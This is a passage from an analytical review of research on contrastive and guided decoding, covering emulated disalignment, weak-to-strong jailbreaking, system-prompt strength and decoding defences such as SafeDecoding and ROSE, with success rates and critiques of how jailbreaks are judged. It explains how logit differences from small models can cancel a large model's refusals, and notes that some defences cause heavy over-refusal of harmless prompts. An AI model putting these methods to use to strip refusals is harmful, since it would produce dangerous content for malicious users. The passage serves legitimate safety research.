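The pattern did not hold at the highest safety levels, where the reversed models were much less harmful than the directly trained ones. Raising the strength widened the gap. In the samples from Llama-2, the reversed models gave brief replies with little room for harm. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a thoroughly harmful answer requires planning across the whole answer, which token-by-token decoding can't provide, as in the earlier example with "Yes" and "Well".

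In the exact formula for a reversed model, as for a guided one, halving the penalty for drifting during safety training has the same effect as doubling the strength α during decoding. The finding that safer models become more harmful is therefore partly built into the formula, and the experiment tests how far token-by-token decoding follows it. The formula also gives a simpler explanation of why the curve bends, since a very safe model reversed at moderate strength has the same problems as a moderately safe one reversed at high strength. This fits Zhou and colleagues' observation that the safest models needed lower strengths for the method to work.

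The experiment's design favours the hypothesis in one respect, because the model that scored the responses was trained on the same preference data as the models it scored. Training and scoring therefore used the same definition of harm. Commercial safety training draws on many sources, so the effects of reversing it may match a judge's definition of harm less closely.

Stronger safety training can still help against some attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested an attack that retrains small instruction-following models on harmless examples until they refuse much less. Models that had refused more at the start kept more of their refusals afterwards. This attack has to weaken the model's refusals, whereas contrastive decoding uses them as a guide, so stronger training could protect a model against retraining while making it more vulnerable to contrastive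 decoding.

### Why harm falls again at high strength

In the open-weight families too, the share of harmful responses rose with strength at first and then fell, including in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. As the strength increased, Zhou and colleagues' sample responses went from hostile but readable to repetitive, and then to harmless nonsense like strings of asterisks or fragments of broken links.

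One reason is that tuning made repetition, formatting errors and gibberish less likely along with harmful answers, and reversal makes all of them more likely again. At low strength, the base model's own probabilities keep the text coherent. As α grows, the contrast outweighs them, and the outputs with the lowest implied reward become the most likely, even if they aren't dangerous. Zhou and colleagues compare this with over-optimization in ordinary training, where optimizing a model too hard for a reward produces outputs that score well but that nobody wanted.

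Another reason is that models estimate the probabilities of very unlikely tokens poorly. A model that gives a token a one-in-a-billion chance has had almost no opportunity to learn whether the right figure is one in a hundred million or one in ten billion. Dividing two such probabilities can produce an enormous ratio from noise alone, as happened with "NetMessage" in the contrastive decoding example. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of all methods that multiply by a ratio of probabilities. Once a stray token is in the text, both models are also continuing text unlike what they saw in training, so their next predictions are probably less reliable too.

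The strength at which the peak occurs depends on the models, so a test at a single strength could miss it. Zhou and colleagues chose one strength for each model family after informal trials on fewer than fifty queries of their own. They note that their main results may therefore understate what the method can do.

### Making an unsafe model worse

None of these experiments shows a decoder overriding a refusal. Emulated disalignment starts from a base model, which has little safety training to overcome. Zhou and colleagues note that base models are already good at producing harmful text, and that the method uses a safety-trained model to make them more harmful. In the table above, the safety-trained models gave harmful responses to the malicious prompt only 2% to 11% of the time under ordinary decoding. The experiment did not test whether a different decoding method could push those models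 into answering. By contrast, amplifying the persona in the crime story starts from the probabilities of the company's safety-trained model.

Decoding can also undo safety training in a trivial sense, since contrasting a tuned model with its base at α = −1 always returns the base model. But anyone who can do this already has the base model and could run it directly. The claim is interesting only if a difference measured on one pair of models can cancel another model's refusals.

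Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that differences carry over between model families. Their method could pair a base model with a safety-trained model from a different family, provided both used the same vocabulary, although pairs from the same family generally worked better. Safety training therefore seems to shift probabilities in at least partly the same direction across families.

### Shifting a large model with small ones

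*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether decoding can override refusals. It used proxy tuning to undo safety training, shifting a much larger safety-trained model's next-token predictions by the difference between those of a small model that answers harmful requests and those of a small safety-trained one. At α = 0, when no shift is applied, the large model refuses as usual, so there are refusals for decoding to override.

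Zhao and colleagues tried this on five large models and two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests) and MaliciousInstruct (100). The table gives the percentage of requests that each model did not refuse.

| Large model | AdvBench, ordinary decoding | AdvBench, shifted | MaliciousInstruct, ordinary decoding | MaliciousInstruct, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 1.3 | 99.4 | 1.0 | 99.0 |
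| Llama2-70B | 0.2 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0 | 100.0 | 89.0 | 100.0 |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7 | 99.2 | 82.0 | 100.0 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that the success rate was at least 99% on all five models, but three of them already answered most of the requests under ordinary decoding. The evidence that decoding can defeat safety training therefore comes almost entirely from the two Llama 2 models. The 70-billion-parameter model refused almost every request under ordinary decoding and almost none after its decoding was shifted. On two broader sets of harmful requests, the shifted Llama 2 models answered 96% to 97%, compared with 13% to 14% for the 13-billion-parameter model under ordinary decoding. Even a model with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the size of the largest Llama 2 model, got that model to answer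 74% of AdvBench.

In the main experiments, the small unsafe model was a safety-trained model that Zhao and colleagues had retrained to comply with harmful requests, so the difference they added came from deliberate training towards harm. When they used the plain base model instead, a much closer test of cancelling safety training, the success rate on Llama 2 fell to between 35% and 40%, still far above the 0% to 1% under ordinary decoding. This shows that a shift measured on small models can cancel some of a large model's refusals, though most of the refusals remained. The results near 100% required retraining as well as decoding, although only a small model was retrained.

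The shifted models did more than copy the small unsafe one. Zhao and colleagues found limited overlap in wording between the two sets of answers, and GPT-4 rated the large model's answers as more harmful, with an average AdvBench score of 4.07 out of 5 for the largest model and 3.47 for the small unsafe one. They attribute this to the difference between the small models shrinking after the first few tokens, so that the large model writes most of the answer on its own.

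### Newer models

Developers have changed their training considerably since Llama 2 came out in 2023. Zhao and colleagues also tested one newer model, Llama 3 70B, and reported a success rate above 95% on MaliciousInstruct. In February 2026, Lu and colleagues ran a more demanding test, repeating the weak-to-strong method on Llama-3.3-70B and on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. The OpenAI model reasons step by step before it answers, and its safety training includes reasoning about safety policies.

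Lu and colleagues also provide the argument for this view with a proof. They imagine that every prompt has a token the large model would have produced before safety training, and they treat the safety-trained model as a biased forecaster of that token. The two small models show how large the bias is. Let *y* be the imagined token, $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $p_{\text{safe}}$ the small models' probabilities, and $p^*$ the result of multiplying the large model's probabilities by $p_{\text{unsafe}}/p_{\text{safe}}$ and rescaling. Then, on average,

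$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p^*(y) - \log p_{\text{large}}(y)\right] \;\geq\; \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{unsafe}} \,\|\, p_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

The left side measures how much better the corrected model predicts the token from before safety training. The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two small models, which grows as safety training moves them further apart. A bigger shift therefore guarantees a bigger recovery, which formalizes the claim that stronger training gives an attacker a larger difference to exploit.

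The proof needs two assumptions. The small unsafe model's probabilities must match how often each token would have occurred, and the small safe model must predict the large one correctly on average. Lu and colleagues call them idealized, and they describe their whole account as a modelling choice rather than a claim about what safety training is. When the assumptions hold only roughly, the guarantee shrinks by an error term. That term would be larger if a developer trained its large model differently from its small ones.

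On Llama-3.3-70B, the methods that Lu and colleagues compared performed about equally well. On gpt-oss-120b, the original weak-to-strong method's success rate stayed below 30%, while a modified rule, designed to be less sensitive to noise in unlikely tokens, matched the success rate of the small unsafe model. Both methods used the same small models, so the original probably failed in large part because of unstable arithmetic, not only because of the newer safety training. The 30% figure therefore doesn't measure how well gpt-oss-120b resists decoding attacks in general, and the 99% figures from 2023 models may not carry over to newer ones.

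### What counted as success

Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. That check can't distinguish a dangerous answer from an irrelevant one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared the same kind of check with a stricter judge that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was. It tested eight prompt-based attacks, none of which altered the decoding. The average success rate was 68.3% by the phrase check and 26.8% by the stricter judge. For an attack that translated requests into less common languages, the rates were 96.0% and 2.7%. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English.

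Gibberish also passes a phrase check, which is a problem when evaluating methods that produce gibberish if applied too strongly. Nguyen and colleagues asked an unmodified Llama 2 model each question 100 times and counted a question as a success if any response passed. The success rate was 100% with the phrase check and 50% with the stricter judge, and some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

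Zhao and colleagues had evidence beyond the phrase check. GPT-4's average harm rating for the largest Llama 2 model rose from 1.00, the lowest possible, to 4.07, which missing refusal phrases alone wouldn't explain. Human raters also agreed with the phrase check on all 100 examples they saw. However, the raters were told to give a zero only for explicit refusals, so their agreement may only confirm that the model hadn't refused. The raters' harm scores correlated at only 0.47 with GPT-4's. A high rating also doesn't always mean a dangerous answer. In one example that GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5, the shifted model explained that people commit tax fraud by filing false returns or none at all, and warned that offenders may face fines and prosecution.

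Trained classifiers make mistakes as well. Lu and colleagues measured success with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared that classifier's labels with human ones on 596 responses and found that about one in six of the responses it flagged were harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for this classifier and three others, including a later version of the Llama Guard that Zhou and colleagues used. Their accuracy fell nearly to chance on responses produced by attacks. Another automatic judge had already labeled all 6,642 of those responses harmful, so the set contained an unusual number of misleading cases. The result is still a reason to doubt small differences between methods. In Zhou and colleagues' own data, for example, reversal made Llama-1 more harmful on one set of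 harmful queries according to Llama Guard (52%, up from 40%), but slightly less harmful according to OpenAI's tool (35%, down from 40%).

One of Lu and colleagues' experiments avoids these problems by using questions with known answers. They used a version of Llama-3.1-70B that other researchers had trained to refuse maths problems, a small model with the same training, and a small model without it. With the original weak-to-strong method, the large model answered 97% to 98% of a set of grade-school problems. It got 46% to 51% of harder competition problems right, depending on how strongly the method was applied. The small model without refusal training got 37% right on its own, and the large model had scored 52% before its refusal training, so the method restored most of the large model's ability as well as its willingness to answer.

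This is the clearest evidence that decoding can undo a trained refusal, and it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of harm. It is also close to a best case for the method. The large and small models had learned the same narrow, artificial refusal, so the difference between the small models was about as good a guide to the large one as an attacker could get. The same method failed on more than 70% of requests to gpt-oss-120b, whose refusals came from far more elaborate training.

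## The case that guidance only strengthens what a prompt already does

Emulated disalignment and the weak-to-strong method both exploit a difference between models trained differently. Guidance between two prompts uses a single model and can amplify only the effect the prompt already has on that model. Dong and colleagues rely partly on this argument when they assess the risks of system prompt strength, which they present as a tool for ordinary developers.

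### A dial for the system prompt

Some developers need something other than a general assistant. A teaching simulation needs a student who makes mistakes, a medical service needs an assistant that declines questions about quantum mechanics, and a simulated survey needs respondents who disagree with one another. A system prompt can describe each of these roles, but it can't control how closely the model sticks to them. Training a separate model for every role would, but each model would require new data and another training run.

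Dong and colleagues instead run the model twice per token on the same conversation, once with the developer's custom system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". These runs give $z_1$ and $z_2$ in the shared formula, respectively. Tokens that any assistant would write get little or no boost, because both prompts make them about equally likely. Sanchez and colleagues had tried the same contrast on one chatbot in 2023. Dong and colleagues test five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and most of their tests use prompts that conflict with the model's training.

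### Following rules and playing a weak student

IFEval is the one benchmark where prompt and training mostly agree. It checks instructions that a program can verify, such as avoiding commas or writing at least 300 words. Dong and colleagues moved these instructions into the system prompt. In another test, the system prompt told the model to answer grade-school maths problems as a weak student or as a strong one. Each cell below shows the percentage correct at α = 0, 1 and 2.

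| Model | IFEval (strict scoring) | Maths as a weak student | Maths as a strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8, 65.0, 60.3 | 88.0, 46.5, 30.0 | 91.0, 89.5, 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9, 68.0, 61.0 | 91.0, 31.5, 11.0 | 92.5, 90.0, 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3, 70.4, 65.6 | 94.5, 44.5, 21.5 | 95.0, 96.5, 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8, 80.3, 76.7 | 43.0, 12.5, 12.5 | 83.5, 75.5, 65.5 |
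| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9, 81.5, 73.9 | 19.0, 13.0, 10.5 | 89.0, 88.0, 81.5 |

On IFEval, α = 1 helped every model, but only Llama-3.1-8B gained much (8.5 points). The table's average gain is about 3 points, lower than the 5.2 in the paper's text. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than under ordinary decoding. Across five paraphrases of the rules, Qwen-2.5-7B scored between 57% and 64% under ordinary decoding and between 65% and 69% at α = 1. The paraphrase that started lowest gained almost 12 points, so guidance can make up for a weakly worded prompt.

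The weak-student effects are much larger. Qwen-2.5-14B's fall from 91% to 11% probably includes some general damage, because its accuracy as a strong student also dropped by 17 points. But at α = 1 it lost about 60 points as a weak student and only 2.5 as a strong one, so most of the effect came from the persona. Training is also easier to override on a maths test, where any confused or broken output counts as a wrong answer, than on harmful requests, where an answer has to be coherent and correct to be of much use.

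Results on the remaining persona tests were more modest. Prompt-Steering gives the model one or five statements describing a persona, then scores how far its answers on personality, politics, ethics and risk shift to match. With one statement, Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.73 at α = 2. Five statements under ordinary decoding scored 0.85, although Dong and colleagues write that guidance lets one statement have the effect of several. In a test of reading level, Qwen-2.5-14B was prompted to write as a "six-year-old" and wrote at grade level 8.2 under ordinary decoding and 6.6 at α = 2. The target was grade 2, so much of the model's tendency to write like an educated adult remained.

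### Refusing off-topic questions

OffTopicEval is the only one of the five benchmarks that measures refusals. Its system prompt restricts the model to one of 21 domains, such as medicine, and the model should answer questions within that domain and refuse the rest. Dong and colleagues tried two contrasts, one with the default prompt as before and one with a negative prompt describing the behaviour to avoid, that of an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. All figures are percentages.

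| Model | On-topic answered: ordinary | Default contrast, α = 2 | Negative prompt, α = 3 | Off-topic refused: ordinary | Default contrast, α = 2 | Negative prompt, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 25.1 | 78.4 | 65.5 | 86.0 | 53.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8 | 75.0 | 93.8 | 33.1 | 59.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4 | 73.1 | 93.6 | 51.9 | 78.6 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 | 43.9 | 96.2 | 17.9 | 80.7 | 62.8 |
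| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3 | 61.0 | 94.4 | 50.3 | 77.2 | 54.6 |

With the default contrast, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81% of off-topic questions, up from 18%, but it answered only 44% of on-topic ones, down from 99%. The paper states that on-topic acceptance stayed stable or rose. That is true with the negative prompt, but with the default contrast acceptance fell in all five models. The default contrast mostly made the models refuse more questions of both kinds. A system prompt that mentions refusing probably makes a refusal slightly more likely even on questions the model should answer, and guidance amplifies that side effect along with the intended effect.

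The negative prompt prevented most of the unwanted refusals of on-topic questions. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 96% of on-topic questions while refusing 63% of off-topic ones, a rise of 45 points. The negative prompt worked less well on other models. Qwen-2.5-7B became more willing to answer off-topic questions as well as on-topic ones. The negative prompt also hardly helped with the benchmark's off-topic questions that were written to trick the model into answering. Llama-3.1-8B refused 1.4% of these under ordinary decoding and 4.8% with the negative prompt, and the other four models refused fewer than before. The default contrast had raised refusals of these questions in every model, so its indiscriminate refusals did offer some protection.

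### Behaviour that training opposes needs more strength

Dong and colleagues conclude that the best guidance strength (α) is higher when a prompt conflicts more with the model's training. Formatting rules worked best at an α between 0.5 and 1, while prompts to refuse to help, feign incompetence or adopt a political persona worked best between 1 and 2. If this holds for safety training, which developers reinforce deliberately, overriding it would take a high α, at which text starts to degrade.

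The pattern is plausible but less tidy than the paper suggests. With the default contrast, Qwen-2.5-7B got its best combined score on OffTopicEval, which rewards both answering and refusing correctly, without guidance. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly better at α = 1 than at α = 2. Damaged text also affects the measures differently. It lowers the IFEval score because it breaks formatting rules, but it improves the score of a model that is supposed to fail at maths. The "best" strength may therefore be higher on the maths test partly because that test doesn't detect the damage.

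Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, describe a similar trade-off for a method that works inside the network, on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. The method adds a constant to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens. In a simplified model of rule-following, they prove that a larger boost makes it exponentially harder for other text to override the instruction, but that too large a boost suppresses details the answer needs.

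### Amplifying what a user says about themselves

Guidance can strengthen personal context as well as instructions. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a model given a statement such as "I am a toddler" with the same model without it. Its strength setting, λ, uses the same scale as α. Fifteen people rated how well 70 film descriptions from Llama-2-7B-chat suited a stated taste, without knowing the strength used for each. Ratings rose with strength (rank correlation 0.67).

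The side effects were small at moderate strength. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3, although numerical problems typically appeared from λ = 4. He et al. also used the method to reduce bias by amplifying a request for unbiased answers. Negative values of λ had a weaker effect than positive ones, so reversing a prompt's effect may be harder than strengthening it.

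In one of their examples, the user had mentioned only that they enjoy comedies. Ordinary decoding described *Blade Runner 2049* as a thought-provoking film that might not make the user laugh. At λ = 3, the model said that Jared Leto's "campy" delivery provides comic relief. Amplifying the user's preference produced a doubtful claim about the film.

### The argument that misuse is limited

Dong and colleagues write that their results show an ability to "override core training objectives at inference time". In their discussion of ethics, they argue that the risk of misuse is limited because the user must state the target behaviour explicitly in the system prompt, the method amplifies existing signals instead of discovering new attacks, and filters on inputs and outputs still work.

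If guidance can override a model's training to be helpful and accurate, we need a reason to think it can't also override the training to be harmless. The experiments don't provide one, because none of the five benchmarks contains harmful requests. Prompt-Steering's "Risks" category scores the views a model states, not whether it helps with anything dangerous. In OffTopicEval, the model is prompted to refuse but trained to answer, which is the reverse of the crime story.

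The need for an explicit instruction offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because the person who wants the harmful behaviour also writes the system prompt. But the instruction does leave evidence, so a company that offered guidance as a setting could read its customers' system prompts and decline to strengthen the worrying ones. Nobody would check the prompts of a person running a model at home.

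An explicit instruction might still prevent accidents if a prompt affects only what it mentions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *The Assistant Axis* that personas have wider effects. They located a direction in the internal state of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that separates the default assistant from the characters a model can play. They then gave the models 275 different roles and asked an unrelated question, then a harmful one. The further a role had moved the model from the default assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Zhong and Li (2026) also found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that refusal depends on persona in two smaller models, although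 suppressing refusal through the persona often produced incoherent text.

Both papers altered or measured internal states, so neither shows what guidance would do. But they suggest that an operator who strengthens a persona for dramatic effect could weaken refusals without asking for that.

The default prompt that Dong and colleagues print for IFEval, "You are a helpful and harmless assistant", adds another unstated influence. Guidance pushes away from whatever the default prompt encourages, so it also pushes away from any effect of the word "harmless", even if the custom prompt never mentions harm. That effect may be tiny. Comparing default prompts with and without the word would be an easy way to find out, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

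Follow-up work has focused on making system prompts harder to ignore. *SyRuP* (2026) combines a contrast of this kind with a learned score for how well each candidate token follows the system prompt. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applies a contrast only at tokens where the user's message has more influence than the system prompt, measuring each one's influence by how much the probabilities change without it. The contrast then shifts the logits back towards the system prompt. When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, this method raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system prompt from 23% to 51%.

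Liu and colleagues' method helps when the system prompt contains the safety rules and a user is trying to break them. It gives the system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user, the assistant's earlier replies, and outside data. There is no higher level for a developer's hard rules, so a harmful system prompt would get the same reinforcement as a protective one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method's effects depend on what the operator wants, and they recommend using it alongside moderation and human oversight.

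### A signal can exist without showing in the text

Guidance only amplifies existing signals, but a signal can be present in the probabilities long before it changes what a model writes. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) traced this in *PromptCD* by giving Llama-2-7B-chat false facts and instructions to rely on them. In one case, telling the model that the official language of France is English raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6. The model still answered "French", whose logit was 0.5 higher.

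If we put those logits, with and without the prompt, into the shared formula, "English" overtakes "French" at an α of only about 0.08. In another of their cases, the prompt gave Arabic as the official language of Spain. That prompt had much less effect, and "Arabic" would overtake "Spanish" only at an α of about 1.8. Under ordinary decoding, both cases look like the same failure, because the model outputs the answer it learned in training instead of the one in the prompt.

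Similarly, one model could refuse by a wide margin that the prompt barely reduces, and another by a margin that the prompt has almost erased. Counting refusals under ordinary decoding can't distinguish them. The claim that guidance only amplifies existing signals is therefore reassuring only if the signal towards a harmful answer is weak, and role prompts alone can produce a strong one. Lu and colleagues tested prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of a persona. Under ordinary decoding, these raised the rate of harmful responses from between 0.5% and 4.5% to between 65% and 89%, depending on the model. In such cases the prompt alone produces most of the harmful responses, and guidance can add little. Guidance's effect is uncertain when a prompt weakens a refusal without quite overturning it.

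Direct evidence shows that contrasting prompts can greatly change how often models refuse, but it comes from an attempt to make them safer. Bi and colleagues contrasted a prompt encouraging safe behaviour with one discouraging it, then tested the models on 1,350 adversarial prompts. The share of responses that a trained classifier judged safe rose from 12% to 95% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 18% to 76% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The formula has no built-in preference for safety, so the gain came from what the prompts asked for. Reversing the prompts might not work equally well, because safety training may make a model much more responsive to a request for caution than to a request to drop it.

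It is also hard to predict which signal guidance will amplify, because a single contrast includes everything that differs between the two prompts. The extra refusals of on-topic questions are one result. *Two Views, Two Strengths* measured the problem for prompts that combine a document with an instruction to use it. The document moved the model's predictions many times more than the instruction did. Giving each its own strength improved accuracy on altered documents by 7.2 points over ordinary sampling, without reducing accuracy on unaltered ones. A crime-story prompt likewise combines a setting, a voice and an order to answer everything, and one value of α strengthens all three.

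The point about filters is correct where a filter is running, and Dong and colleagues recommend content filtering and access controls wherever the public uses the method. But it applies equally to emulated disalignment and the weak-to-strong method, which also leave a separate filter untouched. It concerns the product around a model, not whether guidance can overcome the model's own refusals.

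## The case that the same methods make models safer

The contrast pair sets the direction of guidance, so a provider that chooses the pair can push every reply towards caution, as Bi and colleagues did with two prompts and DExperts did with two models. Others have used similar contrasts to correct replies that begin harmfully or to reduce over-refusal. The practical argument for this view is that most people use a model through a provider, which controls the decoding.

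### Contrasting a model with a more cautious copy

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined Vicuna-7B's first-token probabilities during a successful jailbreak. "Sure" was by far the most likely token, but "Sorry" and other typical refusal openings were still among the top candidates. A defender therefore only has to move a refusal up a few places in the ranking.

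To do this, Xu and colleagues first make a more cautious copy of the model, which they call the expert. They ask the original model 36 harmful questions, use GPT-4 to pick out the answers that refuse, and train the copy on those. When a user's message arrives, both models read it. The decoder takes the most likely tokens from each and lengthens the two lists until at least five tokens appear on both. It discards all other tokens, much as a plausibility cutoff would, and scores the rest:

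$$s = p_{\text{original}} + a\,(p_{\text{expert}} - p_{\text{original}})$$

Xu and colleagues set *a* to 3, which gives the shared formula with the expert as the first condition and a strength of 2, applied to probabilities instead of logits. The decoder uses this formula for only the first two tokens, and then the original model writes the rest of the reply as usual.

In the made-up example below, the first three columns of numbers are for a jailbreak, and the last three are for a harmless question that sounds slightly suspicious.

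| First token | Jailbreak: original | Expert | Score | Harmless question: original | Expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 90% | 55% | −15% | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| "Sorry" | 5% | 40% | 110% | 2% | 27% | 77% |
| "Here" | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The scores are no longer probabilities, but greedy decoding uses only their order. Neither model on its own would refuse the jailbreak under greedy decoding, but the combination does. It also refuses the harmless question, because the expert gave refusal a slightly higher probability than the original did.

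Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding against six jailbreaks on 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. On Vicuna, SafeDecoding reduced the attack success rate from 40–100% to 0–9%. One attack, which hides the request inside nested fictional scenes, still succeeded at least 88% of the time against each of the six other defences they tried. Llama 2 had less room to improve because its highest rate without the defence was 32%. Scores on a general helpfulness test fell by 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2, and replies took 3% to 7% longer to generate.

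In 31 of 250 responses, or about one in eight, the model refused and then complied, which Xu and colleagues call rare. They measure attack success by searching for refusal phrases, so a reply that apologizes and then answers counts as a refusal. The same kind of check made the weak-to-strong attack look better than it was, and here it makes the defence look better. But GPT-4's harm ratings also fell sharply, from an average of 4.7 out of 5 to 1.12 for one attack on Vicuna, so most of the improvement must be real.

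The helpfulness tests were not designed to detect over-refusal. In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues later ran SafeDecoding on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and reported that over-refusal by Llama 2 rose from 18% to 80%. The exact figures are doubtful because the paper's definition of over-refusal is muddled and describes counting full compliance as refusal. But we would expect a large increase from the arithmetic in the table.

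### Contrasting a safe prompt with a harmful one

SafeDecoding needs a second model. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, use one model with two system prompts. The first asks for safe, honest and helpful answers, and the second, the "reverse prompt", asks for the opposite. At every token, the decoder multiplies the logits from the reverse prompt by a number *a* and subtracts them from the logits for the safe prompt. For *a* below 1,

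$$z_1 - a z_2 = (1-a)\left[z_1 + \frac{a}{1-a}\,(z_1 - z_2)\right]$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't change the order of the tokens, so under greedy decoding this is the shared formula with α = *a*/(1 − *a*). Zhong and colleagues used *a* = 0.5 for open-ended answers, which corresponds to α = 1.

The gains depended heavily on the model. On CValues, a test of whether a model can recognize safe and responsible answers, Alpaca-7B improved from 68.8% to 72.5%, while Qwen-chat-7B, which already had preference training, went from 89.19% to 89.25%. On open-ended questions, where ChatGPT judged the answers, the largest gain was about 14 points.

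It isn't clear how much of this came from the harmful content of the reverse prompt. When Zhong and colleagues contrasted the safe prompt with no system prompt, Alpaca-7B kept about 70% of its improvement on CValues. A nonsense prompt about a "pineapple-scented juggler" worked slightly better. On a second, broader safety test, though, contrasting with no prompt made the model worse and the nonsense prompt didn't help, while the harmful reverse prompt gave a gain of about one point.

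Zhong and colleagues also found that ROSE helped most when the reverse prompt on its own reduced safety the most. When the reverse prompt barely changes a model's output, the decoder has little difference to amplify, so the method helps least with models whose safety training is already strong.

On newer models, ROSE can be less safe than ordinary decoding. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that change a model's behaviour without training, including ROSE and, separately, a plain safety prompt. That prompt is the default one for Llama 2 and is essentially the safe prompt in ROSE. Each cell below gives the percentage under ordinary decoding, with the safety prompt alone, and with ROSE. GCG and AutoDAN are automated methods of writing jailbreaks.

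| Model | Plain harmful requests refused | GCG success | AutoDAN success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 67.5, 90.0, 82.5 | 78.0, 10.0, 18.0 | 76.0, 61.0, 25.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.5, 100, 99.0 | 39.5, 29.0, 30.5 | 1.0, 1.5, 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5, 97.5, 83.0 | 58.0, 5.5, 14.0 | 71.0, 52.5, 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0, 97.5, 70.0 | not tested | not tested |

Si and colleagues conclude that methods of this type bring modest but consistent gains in safety, but their figures for ROSE are less favourable. ROSE greatly reduced the success of AutoDAN on two models, but it also reduced refusals of plainly harmful requests on the two Llama 3.1 models. The safety prompt alone did better than ROSE on plain requests for all four models, and against GCG for all three models tested. Adding the contrast therefore often undid part of the prompt's benefit.

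A likely reason is that telling a well-trained model to be harmful makes it more likely to refuse. Suppose "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 3 points with the safe prompt and by 5 points with the reverse prompt. At α = 1, guidance shrinks the lead to 3 + (3 − 5) = 1, so a method meant as a defence makes refusal less likely. Si and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that unsafe responses seem particularly hard to elicit from Llama 3 models. They also count refusals by matching phrases, so some of the lost refusals may have become safe answers with different wording.

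ROSE had some advantages over the safety prompt. Mistral wrongly refused 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts with ROSE and 23% with the prompt alone, compared with 9% under ordinary decoding. ROSE also raised scores on a test of common misconceptions for every model. But it increased the time per reply on Llama 2 from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds.

### Strengthening the operator's rules

Guidance can also make a model follow an operator's safety rules more closely. In early 2025, Mu and colleagues contrasted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's predictions with and without its system prompt, using a plausibility cutoff. On one test they also tried removing only the detailed rules instead of the whole prompt. They repeated the experiment on a version they had trained further to follow system prompts, first on good examples and then on preferences between responses. The table gives the percentage of cases passed without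 guidance and at the best guidance strength.

| Test | Original model | Preference-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases based on real system prompts | 51.9, 57.7 | 66.5, 68.2 |
| Conversations full of unrelated tasks | 63.3, 78.8 | 81.3, 83.9 |
| Formatting rules in the system prompt | 66.6, 77.2 | 84.0, 85.1 |
| Attempts to steal or bypass an access code | 55.4, 61.0 | 77.8, 79.7 |
| Rules that users try to break (S-RuLES) | 62.3, 64.0 | 85.3, 86.6 |

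Mu and colleagues tried ten guidance strengths, up to α = 1, and reported the best one for each test, which slightly overstates the benefit of guidance. The tuned version's gains and the original model's gain on S-RuLES are small enough to be noise. The paper's summary table gives the original model a starting score of 54.9 on S-RuLES, which makes a gain of under two points look like nine. On every test, the tuned version without guidance also beat the original model with it, so an operator with the resources to train the model would do better to train it than to rely on guidance alone.

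The researchers were surprised that guidance worked, because models usually perform best under the conditions they were trained in, and those don't include altered logits. They suggest that guidance "may be amplifying mechanisms for enforcing system prompt precedence" that the model already has. If so, guidance would strengthen the model's tendency to put the system prompt first, which is what a defender wants.

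The results only partly support this. Guidance did almost nothing on S-RuLES, where precedence matters because the user contradicts the system prompt. The two largest gains came on tests where the model mainly had to retain its instructions. A simpler explanation is that guidance helps the model retain the system prompt without affecting which instruction it follows in a conflict.

### What the contrast does to ordinary replies

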